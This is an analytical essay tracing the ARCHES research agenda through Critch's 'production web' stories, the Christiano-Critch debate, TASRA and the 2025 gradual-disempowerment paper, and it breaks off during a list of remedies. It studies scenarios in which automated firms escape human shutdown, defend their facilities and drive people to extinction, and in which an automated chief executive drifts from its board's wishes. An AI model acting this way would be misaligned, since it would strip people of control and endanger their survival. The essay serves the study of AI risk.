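# Did research on gradual disempowerment revive the ARCHES agenda for many people and many AI systems?

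## What did ARCHES propose for many people and many AI systems?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), is a report on how technical research in artificial intelligence (AI) might lower the risk of human extinction. It lists 29 research directions. Most concern a single person or a single AI system, but the last four concern a world in which many people rely on many AI systems. Two of those four address how people and AI systems could coexist, one by teaching AI systems to respect a social contract and the other by finding stable arrangements in which nobody gains by replacing a person with a machine. In January 2025 Krueger co-wrote a paper on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people step by step, without any takeover by machines. That paper appears to address a similar concern.

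Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. CHAI announced the paper on 30 May in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), and the circulated version is dated 11 June. The two wrote for AI researchers who already took some interest in extinction risk and wanted to know where technical work might start. They did not try to show that extinction was likely or to rank the research directions. They focused on extinction rather than a broader notion of catastrophe because it is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. ARCHES therefore does not cover futures in which people survive but live badly.

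### Prepotent AI and delegation

The central term of *ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is prepotent AI. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. On the paper's web page, Critch defines it more loosely as AI that transforms the world and that coordinated human effort cannot turn off, or can turn off only with great difficulty.

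Prepotence requires less than superintelligence, which means outthinking the best human minds in nearly every field. Critch and Krueger argue that it doesn't even require general intelligence, comparing it to a virus that kills a far more intelligent host by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. A prepotent system can also consist of many machines. Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-making units as an "AI system", whether or not the units cooperate or come from the same maker, so a whole economy of machines could qualify.

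Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent AI would be dangerous because most large changes to the planet would leave it unfit for people, unless someone took care to prevent that. People need a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. This "human fragility argument" is weaker than it first looks, because they treat the change almost as a random draw from all possible changes, and the people who build AI presumably want to survive. Critch and Krueger concede that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they decline to estimate how much would be enough.

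ARCHES describes the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. The paper favors this term over "alignment", the usual term for making an AI system behave according to someone's values, because alignment becomes hard to define when many people or systems are involved. If several people disagree, it is unclear whom the system should align with. It is also unclear whether ten systems count as aligned if each faithfully serves its own owner but together they cause a disaster.

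Critch and Krueger divide delegation into four kinds, labeled by the number of people and then the number of AI systems. Directions 1 to 12 concern single/single delegation, in which one person delegates to one system. Eight more concern single/multi delegation, with one person and several systems, and five concern multi/single delegation, with several people sharing one system. Directions 26 to 29 concern multi/multi delegation, with many people and many systems. A "single" stakeholder may also be an institution if it is unified enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when a real institution meets that condition.

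Critch and Krueger compared ARCHES with five earlier technical agendas and judged that four did not directly address AI systems serving more than one stakeholder. They thought the fifth, a 2015 agenda by Stuart Russell and colleagues, touched on the subject in its section on law and ethics.

For each kind of delegation, ARCHES asks whether people keep three capacities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey what it should do, whether through code, data or conversation. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail. For example, a chief executive, Alice, who delegates to an employee, Bob, needs some idea of what Bob can do, a way to explain her wishes, and the power to cancel his building pass if he starts to behave erratically. Pulling a machine's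 plug is in a sense one more instruction, but ARCHES classes it as control because it overrides all the others.

### From one system to many

Suppose a company builds a powerful AI system that reliably does what the company wants. More people soon acquire a stake in it. Outsiders see how much it can do and press for a share of ownership or control. The creators may also disagree over how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question. The number of systems grows too, because the creators can earn money by selling copies, and rival groups that have seen what is possible have commercial and intellectual reasons to build their own.

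Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis is that soon after methods exist for one stakeholder to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will likely be incentives for others to acquire or share control of the system, for someone to replicate its capabilities, or both. The thesis concerns only these incentives and their timing, so one can accept it and still expect the resulting mix of people and AI systems to function well.

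Research on one person with one system helps research on the larger cases, which build on it, but deploying such systems can make the larger cases more dangerous. If a breakthrough lets firms release several powerful systems, each serving a different customer, a multi/multi situation exists at once, and designers who studied one user with one system have not allowed for the ways the systems and their users affect one another. Society usually learns from premature releases of this sort, but it would have no chance to do so if one ended in extinction.

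Critch and Krueger consider whether anyone should work on this in advance. They describe an optimistic view that people and institutions could coordinate by ordinary, non-technical means once powerful systems arrive. Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical rules without a formal hierarchy.

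On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to collectively use powerful AI systems safely unless researchers had already prepared technical solutions. ARCHES cites two precedents. In the First World War, generals used outdated tactics against machine guns and mustard gas, and in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading algorithms with competing owners produced a sudden stock-market plunge. Critch and Krueger also consider what would happen if, ten years from now, half of all people could think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. A sudden spread of capable AI systems could unsettle society similarly.

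None of these precedents carries much weight alone. The fourteen years from discovery to treaty are reassuring only if there is a similar amount of time to respond to AI. The flash crash is good evidence that programs written for rival owners can jointly produce something none of the owners intended, but it was far less serious than human extinction. Critch and Krueger do not choose between the two forecasts. They take the precautionary view that pessimism is most useful when it prevents its own predictions from coming true, and conclude that it is wise to think through multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world urgently needs the answers. They present this as a value judgement and leave readers to decide how much effort it justifies, compared with making single systems safe.

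Critch went further in an interview about ARCHES with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He said the most likely source of existential risk was the side effects of many AI systems and stakeholders competing where industry has no natural incentive to deal with the problem.

The technical preparation that ARCHES offers for this situation consists of four directions:

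- Direction 26, capacity oversight criteria: work out what resources a research group would need to build prepotent AI, so that outsiders know whom to inspect.
- Direction 27, social contract learning: enable AI systems to learn and respect the implicit terms on which people and institutions live together.
- Direction 28, reimplementation security: prevent individual stakeholders from modifying or rebuilding AI systems in ways that endanger everyone else.
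- Direction 29, human-compatible equilibria: find stable situations in which nobody gains by replacing the human participant with an AI system.

Directions 26 and 28 deal with who may build or alter powerful AI systems. Directions 27 and 29 deal with how people and AI systems live together once the systems are in general use, so they are the two to look for in the later work on gradual disempowerment.

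### Economic displacement and enfeeblement

The passage of ARCHES that most resembles that later work comes before the research directions, in a catalogue of risks. Critch and Krueger divide these risks into two tiers. Tier 1 contains ways prepotent AI that people cannot survive might come into use, such as by accident, by theft or because several groups each supplied a part. Tier 2 contains social conditions that make such events more likely. One of these, Type 2b, is the economic displacement of humans.

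In the scenario, AI systems gradually replace human workers until machines and automated firms do most of the trading and consuming. Critch and Krueger write that many people would find this bleak, but that it does not yet threaten human survival. Autonomous companies, which run without people, then appear. Idealists might set them up to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient. These companies outcompete the human institutions around them, then move into mining, oil drilling and forestry to supply the raw materials that the other companies need. Some combination of them may eventually be able to sustain and expand an economy with no people in it.

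People influence companies largely by having something to trade, so they lose that leverage once the companies need neither human labour nor human customers. The machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent even though no single company is, and since no one in particular decided to create it, no one has taken responsibility for making it safe. Its waste and resource use would endanger people by default. Critch and Krueger allow one way out, in which the leading companies coordinate to provide, or at least permit, something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what people produce.

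This argument has a gap, because people who had lost their trade leverage might still be able to stop the process. Governments can revoke charters, seize property and cut off electricity, and prepotence requires that humanity could not halt the process even if it acted unanimously. Critch and Krueger write only that a self-sustaining machine economy could be prepotent, and they do not explain what would have happened to courts, police and armies by then. To fill this gap, an account of displacement would have to cover the state as well as the economy.

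ARCHES discusses human enfeeblement (Type 2c) more briefly. If machines take over most mental and physical work, people may grow weaker in mind and body, and a weakened society might mismanage the dangerous technologies it inherits. Critch and Krueger recommend tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy and other measures of ability to detect any decline.

For economic displacement, ARCHES proposes a different remedy: coordination mechanisms that keep both people and human-aligned AI systems economically relevant. It gives this idea one sentence and doesn't describe such a mechanism there. Of the 29 directions, Direction 29 comes closest, and ARCHES justifies it by pointing to displacement and the enfeeblement that might follow. Direction 27 is more loosely related, through the suggestion that keeping some forms of social order may be necessary to avoid Tier 2 conditions in general.

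### Telling pick-up, continuation and reinvention apart

The worry about displacement predates ARCHES. Critch and Krueger cite several earlier writers on automation and unemployment, and they credit the idea of a machine economy beyond human influence to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing. A later author could have drawn the same worry from any of these sources, so a resemblance to ARCHES is weak evidence of its influence.

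"Revival" might mean pick-up, continuation or reinvention. Pick-up is work that builds on a named ARCHES direction. Continuation is work by the same people, or along the same line of argument, that doesn't take up the direction itself. Reinvention is reaching the same idea without reference to ARCHES. In the study of science, the closest match to a full revival is delayed recognition. *Forsaking your own* (2025) describes a "sleeping beauty" as a paper that attracts few or no citations for years, until a later paper, the "prince", cites it and its citations start to climb. For ARCHES, that would mean a particular later work sent researchers back to Direction 27 or 29.

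Five tests help show how a piece of work relates to an ARCHES research direction: whether it cites ARCHES, shares authors with it, addresses the same problem, uses the same method, and reaches a result that answers the direction's question.

Citations are the easiest test of whether later research took up the ARCHES agenda, but they are easy to overrate. For *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues surveyed 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references in their own papers, and the researchers rated 54% of those references as having had minor or very minor influence. A passing mention of ARCHES is therefore weak evidence that a paper took up its agenda.

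A missing citation is weak evidence too. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) searched physics papers for phrases that experts associate with one founding work, and estimated that founding papers receive about as many allusions without a citation as with one. But the effect depends on a distinctive phrase and shows up mostly around well-known work, where the founding papers averaged 434 citations each. "Human-compatible equilibria" is distinctive enough to search for, but "social contract" is an old term from political philosophy that an AI researcher could use without having read ARCHES.

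A shared author knew of the earlier work but did not necessarily use it, since an author can keep a worry and drop the research programme that went with it.

The tests of problem and method work best together. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, argue that citation links alone cannot identify independent discoveries, because papers cite the same source for different reasons and may belong to unrelated fields, so one must also check whether they address similar problems. In one of their cases, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Turing in 1937 both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Church with a formal calculus of functions and Turing with an imaginary computing machine. When papers share a problem but use different methods, as these did, their authors could have reached it independently. If a later paper on human replacement also used program equilibrium (a pair of programs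 such that neither owner gains by replacing their program after seeing the other's), the unusual tool that ARCHES suggests for Direction 29, borrowing would be much easier to believe.

The hardest test to pass is whether later work produced results on Directions 27 and 29. A paper might cite ARCHES, share an author with it and raise the same concern about loss of bargaining power, yet make no progress on either direction beyond where it stood in 2020. A result on Direction 27 would be an AI system that has learned to respect social terms nobody spelled out for it. A result on Direction 29 would be a role that a person holds because no one would gain by replacing them.

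## How did the idea of people being displaced without a takeover develop from 2020 to 2024?

The worry about economic displacement reappeared in four publications between ARCHES and the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. Three were online posts by Critch, and he wrote the fourth with Stuart Russell, his colleague at CHAI. Krueger did not co-write any of them.

### Why aligning one system with one user is not enough

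In November 2020, five months after ARCHES, Critch published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a survey of which fields of AI research might help humanity survive. About half of his motivation was a concern that progress in alignment, which usually dealt with one person and one system, would not be enough for existential safety. He defined existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to or worse than human extinction, a slightly broader definition than the one in ARCHES.

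Part of the trouble was that some people used "alignment" both in its usual technical sense and for the much larger goal of society as a whole developing and using AI in ways that fit human values. Critch thought the larger goal deserved its own name and suggested "global alignment", "civilizational alignment" or "universal AI alignment". He didn't choose among them, and he used "alignment" in the narrow sense for the rest of the post. When he introduced "civilizational alignment", he didn't attach a method to it.

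Critch argues for looking beyond single systems by considering what happens if alignment succeeds. In his scenario, the pressures behind the multiplicity thesis in ARCHES spread powerful AI to many organizations. The world then becomes too fast and complicated for people to follow, and they lose the ability to hold the economy accountable for their wellbeing. He also argues that progress on alignment brings this "alignment revolution" closer, leaving governments less time to negotiate treaties.

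Aligned systems could help people understand and govern the new world. Critch rejected leaving such questions to future AI because people who hadn't worked on them would be unable to check the answers. That is a good reason to do some of the work in advance, but aligned advisers could still be useful.

He also calculated that if society performs an AI-related operation a million times, each one must be at least 99.99994% safe to give even a 55% chance that none causes a disaster. This is correct if failures are independent and a single failure is enough for disaster. Societies often notice and correct errors, so the calculation is more useful for illustrating the effect of scale than for estimating any real risk.

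For technical work, Critch favored computational social choice, the study of algorithms that combine many people's information and preferences into group decisions. He hoped it would help develop an "algorithmic social contract", a set of broadly agreeable principles that algorithms should obey in their dealings with society, and he credited Iyad Rahwan with already making the case for one. Researchers could prepare for what he called governance demands, such as a public demand that AI be fair, by showing early that companies could meet them, because it is harder for a company to call a demand impossible once someone has published a way to meet it.

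Of the ideas in the four publications, Critch's 2020 proposal for an algorithmic social contract is the closest to Direction 27. Under Direction 27, AI systems would learn the unwritten terms on which people already live together, whereas Critch proposed that people work out terms for algorithms and eventually codify them.

The post also contains an early description of displacement without a takeover. Critch warned that multi-agent reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train several AI systems to interact, might make machines better at cooperating with each other. Humans could then become "gradually disenfranchised," he wrote, and perhaps be displaced entirely by machines that cooperate faster and better. The same concern applies to Direction 29, since research on stable cooperation between programs could help the programs exclude people.

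### The production web

The 2020 post gave no concrete account of how any of this would end in extinction. Critch supplied one in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), with input on the concept from Thomas Krendl Gilbert. A "multipolar" future has several powerful actors instead of a single dominant one. A RAAP is a group process that tends to run its course regardless of which members carry out which steps.

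Critch's everyday example of a robust, agent-agnostic process is a group walking to a restaurant. It is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different moments without changing the destination. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave it. Critch thought some routes to extinction might work the same way, so that correcting or shutting down one AI system or company would achieve little.

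The main illustration is a story called the "production web". In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants". The assistants read a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can manage their staff directly. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind their competitors, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

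The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing eventually form a web that needs nothing from other companies. Most of its human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and consumers get plenty of cheap goods. The firms abandon bank money for faster digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Lawsuits also fail, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers seem to be doing well.

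Board members then begin to wonder whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure of the answer, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs, so the companies no longer have to please anyone. Although no machine ever seizes power, production gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people cannot survive.

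In version 1b, coding assistants come first instead, and engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In version 1c, the banks automate and keep pace, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries offer looser rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Citizens ask for a shutdown, but governments see no way to achieve one short of civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. In version 1d, autonomous organizations trade in a new digital currency and reach a similar position in little more than a year.

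All the versions end in extinction, and Critch compares them to argue that the details matter less than the pressure to produce. He describes this pressure as a control loop that keeps eliminating slower producers, which pushes the economy back toward automation whenever something diverts it. The loop works the same way whether managers or engineers are replaced first.

Critch wrote the endings of the versions as well as the beginnings, so the similar endings can explain the concept but can't show that a real economy would behave this way. Version 1c is the most useful because it explains why governments would fail to stop a machine economy, which ARCHES did not. Countries compete for investment, and their own citizens depend on the machine economy. This explanation still has to assume that the larger states never agree on common rules.

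The concept points to a different remedy. If the process is to blame rather than individual agents, the natural response is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. Those who blame the agents would instead try to make sure that every AI system and company strongly prefers to keep people alive and in charge. Critch considered both responses valuable and arguably necessary. He left open what level of competition is tolerable in a given industry, and what its companies would need to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative.

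He called this a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a good result. Direction 29 would have fitted here, because a role in which nobody gains by replacing a person is such a result. But Critch cites ARCHES only for Type 2b, its scenario of economic displacement, and names neither Direction 27 nor Direction 29. His list of precursors to the production web also includes the "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies running without people, which the blogger Scott Alexander described in 2016.

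### Would aligned firms let this happen?

The 2021 post led to a long argument in the comments. Alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano thought the companies in the story go wrong for the familiar reason that their AI systems do not serve their owners.

Christiano asked what would happen if each firm's AI were aligned with its shareholders. The firm would still automate, join the production web and produce as efficiently as possible, because that makes money. But it would eventually deliver the proceeds to its shareholders, who need to eat and breathe. If food or oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories, and it would have warned the board long before. No AI in the story protects its shareholders this way, so Christiano concluded that the machines must be badly misaligned.

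One possible answer is that firms which spend money on people lose out to firms which reinvest everything. Christiano thought this effect was far too slow to matter. He considered a person who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same rate of return, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his case. Either way, the person would be thousands of times richer than before.

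Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition can reduce it. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to hold fewer of them, even after it warns that its decisions will then match the members' wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down together, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make one harder to reach. The system follows its instructions at each step while the company drifts away from what the board members value.

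Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owner content in the short run while drifting from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment, so the two were partly disagreeing about what "misalignment" means. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the scenario for a newsletter on alignment research, thought that failures to align the systems and to coordinate both made it more plausible, and that fixing either would make it hard to believe. He guessed that technical researchers would do somewhat more good by working on alignment.

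Christiano's objection shows that competition alone is not enough. If AI systems can keep serving their owners' long-term interests with little disadvantage, the owners, at least, should survive. Critch's reply shows that owners who could have loyal systems may still have reasons to loosen their control, but not that the advantage of doing so is large enough to force everyone else to follow, as his story requires. Christiano pressed him on this. Critch had suggested that the production-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate with one another better than the societies as wholes would. Christiano asked why American manufacturers would share their insights with Chinese ones when they could profit more by keeping or selling them. Critch answered that highly automated firms might strike deals more readily, and said he planned another post to clear up the confusions.

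The argument about shareholders also leaves out people who own no shares. They gain from a loyal firm only if someone makes it share its profits, and Christiano pointed to taxes as the way to do that. His case is therefore strongest where governments still tax wealth and redistribute some of it.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, argued that governments could step in. The United States, China and a few allies control most of the AI industry and have legal and physical power over the companies in it. Honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them too, and only a handful of governments would have to agree on a response. Critch was less confident, putting at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures racing to the bottom until people died out this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single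 power. Shulman's argument is a serious problem for version 1c, provided that leaders believe the warnings and still control the state. Participants said little about whether a government would keep serving citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needed, a question the 2025 paper takes up.

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He had drafted it some months earlier, described Critch's story as similar in many ways, and credited a wider community that had been refining such stories together. A later author could therefore have picked up the scenario from that community without taking anything from ARCHES.

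### A risk with no one responsible

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) brought the production web to a more academic audience by including it in a taxonomy of ways AI could harm a whole society. The taxonomy classifies harms by who is accountable, based on whether a single group created the technology and whether its creators expected a major effect, foresaw harm, intended harm, or acted for a state. The production web is a Type 1 harm, "diffusion of responsibility", in which no company, army or movement is primarily accountable. Critch had noted in 2020 that legal systems find it easier to define and punish harm when there is a responsible party, which Type 1 harms lack.

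Critch and Russell break the story into four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is still helping the people who use it.
2. Competition leads institutions to hand over control, because automation makes them faster and because fast companies prefer to deal with other fast companies.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow down or stop.
4. The automated companies close the loop, supplying and buying from one another, and production and consumption no longer give them a reason to protect people.

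They also changed the companies' goals from loosely "maximizing production" in 2021 to a blend of profit, size, market share and status in 2023. Each company's software learned this blend by imitating human executives. The new goal partly answers Christiano's question about where such a goal would come from, since many firms already behave as if they had it. But Critch and Russell still describe the result as misaligned with human survival, so his objection applies to the new version too. The ending is less certain than before. In the best case, people manage a shutdown and then endure decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. In the worst, they lose a war with the companies or die before they can organize a defense.

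Critch and Russell illustrate a closed loop with algal blooms, which live on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poison swimmers as a side effect. They illustrate dependence with ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the tree. The ant comparison is more helpful because it suggests why people might hesitate to switch off a harmful system that feeds them. Neither comparison shows that an economy which people built and owned would escape their control.

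Critch and Russell propose mostly institutional remedies. They want governments to regulate algorithms much as they regulate food and drugs, and an institution to monitor the worldwide "algorithmic economy" and assess whether humanity can still shut it down. Companies might have to report their use of computing power as they do their use of money. On the technical side, Critch and Russell call for a new discipline that draws on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. It might start with simple models of the settings in which algorithms operate, perhaps in a notation like the diagrams software engineers use to document their systems.

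The taxonomy's more detailed technical proposals concern other dangers. Critch and Russell discuss program obfuscation as a defense against criminal misuse. It scrambles software so that nobody can remove a safety check, a purpose close to that of Direction 28. They also propose training an AI mediator to help prevent wars, using a cooperative video game in which Alice knows the goal, Bob holds the controller, and the mediator suggests messages for Alice to send him.

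On many people delegating to many AI systems, Critch and Russell write only that researchers will eventually need a good formalism, although ARCHES had set out four directions for this case three years earlier. Their taxonomy keeps the vocabulary of single/single and multi/multi delegation, but its reference list does not include ARCHES. They also call for "a new social contract", meaning that society should continually examine companies for the effects of their algorithms, as it does with food and drug companies. They assign the academic side of this task to social scientists, and the task differs from Direction 27 in ARCHES.

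### Industrial dehumanization

By October 2024 the idea had become Critch's main concern. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at about 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He attributed the other 50 to humanity getting through that stage and then gradually ceding control, as automation spreads to enough industries to sustain an economy without people. He called this "extinction by industrial dehumanization". He expected most of this risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

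These were Critch's personal forecasts at the time, not derived from a model. They are hard to compare with his 2021 numbers, because "at least 10%" was only a lower bound and covered the whole century. The explanation clearly did change. In 2021 the boards all wished that everyone would slow down. In 2024 Critch expected 1% to 10% of people to willingly tolerate the replacement of humanity, and to gain power because of it. He called their attitude "successionism" and thought that more than 1% of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10%, already held it.

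This gives Critch a much better answer to Christiano, because people could now die out even if the AI systems obeyed their owners perfectly. But it relies on a new and doubtful premise. His figure for developers comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey, and he does not show that successionists would outcompete everyone else. One commenter objected that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. The scenario is also less agent-agnostic than it was in 2021, because it now matters a good deal who owns the machines.

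The proposed remedy had changed the most since ARCHES. Critch wanted the world to give permanent priority to industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries have a commercial interest in keeping their customers alive, and they could lobby for humanity as other industries lobby for themselves. His own contribution was a company that uses AI to gather patients' medical records, research their health questions and prepare them for appointments. When asked how people could keep such influence without economic, political or military power, he replied that they couldn't, and that survival almost by definition required keeping some economic or political power.

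This comes closer to Direction 29 than anything in the earlier posts, because a patient is hard to replace in healthcare. However, Direction 29 requires that nobody gain by replacing the person, and a thriving health industry does not remove the incentive to do so. An investor might still earn more from a company that serves machines, and patients need an income to remain customers. Critch offers the plan as a business strategy and does not analyze whether it would be stable.

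After working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015 and 2016, he had taken a more formal approach to the problem, looking for ways to reduce multipolar risks through open-source game theory. This field studies programs that can read one another's code, and it produced the idea of program equilibrium. He then tried video games built around caretaking relationships, and finally healthcare. He had done the most to develop the displacement argument, but by 2024 he was no longer working mainly with the tool that ARCHES had suggested for Direction 29.

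## What does the 2025 gradual-disempowerment paper argue, and what does it take from ARCHES?

*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared online in January 2025, three months after Critch published his forecast of industrial dehumanization. Its authors are Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. Only Krueger had co-written ARCHES. Kulveit leads a research group in Prague on the alignment of complex systems, a subject close to the paper's, so he too could have been a source of its ideas.

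The paper came out again that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. ICML position papers argue for a point of view, rather than reporting a method or a result as ordinary papers do. Acceptance means reviewers thought the argument was worth considering, but it is only weak evidence that the forecast is right. The paper has no experiments and no formal model.

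### Six claims about people and the systems they live in

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated betrayal by machines. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if AI improved step by step and no system ever tried to seize power. Their answer rests on six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
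2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
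5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

The second claim is the most original. The paper calls the deliberate acts explicit alignment and the dependence on human participation implicit alignment. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. A government department can only do what its officials can think of and are willing to carry out. If an order is cruel or absurd enough, some of them will delay it, leak it or refuse. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, and a department that replaced its officials with obedient software would lose it even if no law changed.

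Explicit alignment partly depends on implicit alignment. Consumers influence what companies make only if they have money to spend, and most households get theirs from work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as labour's share of income falls, households lose purchasing power unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. A shrinking share of a growing economy can still be a larger amount, though. If labour's share fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew twentyfold, workers would earn twice as much in total. But with a tenth of their former share of income, they would have correspondingly less influence on what companies make. These workers would be worse off only relative to the rest of the economy. The paper also considers absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs.

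Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Until now, people have had to create stories, beliefs and customs, pass them on and choose to adopt them, which limits how much a widespread idea can harm those who hold it. AI can already write, compose and keep people company. If AI systems come to create and spread most culture, ideas could thrive because they hold attention or suit other AI systems, even if they harm people. This argument is harder to assess than the economic one because people have always spread some ideas that harmed them, and Kulveit and colleagues have no measure of how well culture serves people now.

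### What happens when a state stops needing its taxpayers

ARCHES left open what governments would be doing while a machine economy escaped human influence. The most detailed answer in *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns tax.

Governments in rich democracies raise most of their revenue from what people earn and spend. This gives even a selfish government reasons to look after its citizens. Healthy, educated workers earn more and pay more tax, and the government loses revenue when people are angry enough to strike or emigrate.

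Automation could change this. Suppose taxes on wages supply 70 of every 100 units of a government's revenue, and a school programme that costs 10 units would raise wages by a fifth. The programme would bring in 14 units, more than it costs. If AI companies did most of the work and taxes on wages supplied only 5 units, the same programme would bring in only 1. The government would lose its financial reason to fund the programme, even if it cared about its citizens as much as before.

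In the plain-language summary of *Position*, Kulveit and colleagues conclude that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. In the full paper, they compare such states to rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by income from oil, gas or minerals. A government that does not rely on taxing its citizens has less need to give them a say.

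The comparison is helpful, but the historical cases are mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall. But it kept taxing wages heavily, so its government never stopped depending on its workers. In some Gulf monarchies, citizens live comfortably but have very little political power, either because they lost it or because they never had it.

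Every oil state still needs people to staff its ministries, police and army. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd must find troops who are willing. AI could end governments' reliance on these people as well as on taxes, so the comparison with rentier states may understate the danger. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give governments far more influence over what people believe and do, making it harder for citizens to organize just as they lose their leverage.

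The tax argument shows that a government's incentives could change, but not that citizens would lose their votes. For some time after the tax base shifted, voters could still remove a government that neglected them. The paper's conclusion therefore also depends on elections weakening, through propaganda, corporate influence or automated policing. Each is possible, but the argument for them is weaker than the argument about revenue.

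### How trouble spreads, and why redistribution may not contain it

People who notice their economic position weakening could seek laws that protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to resist by spending some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the companies succeed, the new rules make them richer, and they have more to spend on the next campaign. Managers and politicians who resist automation tend to lose their positions to others who accept it.

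Redistribution is the most obvious response. In 2021, Christiano had pointed to taxes as the way for people without shares to benefit from loyal firms. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, so that nobody would need a job to live well.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden from the economy to the state. A family that lives on wages can survive a hostile or incompetent government for a while. If the same family lives entirely on government payments, it has no other income, and by then the government has lost much of its financial reason to keep paying. A change of policy can therefore do more damage when the scheme replaces wages more fully.

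Retired people are a partial counterexample. They already live on transfers in many countries, and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions, largely because so many of them vote. But the workers who fund those pensions expect to receive pensions themselves, and the owners of an AI company would have no such expectation about a basic income. Giving everyone shares in the companies instead of a payment would help only as long as courts enforced shareholders' rights, and courts are part of the state too. The shifted burden is a good reason to distrust redistribution as the only protection, but it doesn't show that redistribution would fail in a country whose voters still had power.

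### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues first call for better measurements. Economists could track how much income goes to labour and count AI's contribution separately from labour and capital. Other researchers could look for signs of declining human influence in culture and government. ARCHES had also recommended measurement, but of people's abilities, such as literacy and attention span, which could all be high even in a society that had lost control of its economy.

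A second group of proposals would limit the influence of AI. Governments could require human decision-makers in critical areas, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax the revenue they generate. Because these rules cost money, a country that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors, so the rules would probably need international agreement.

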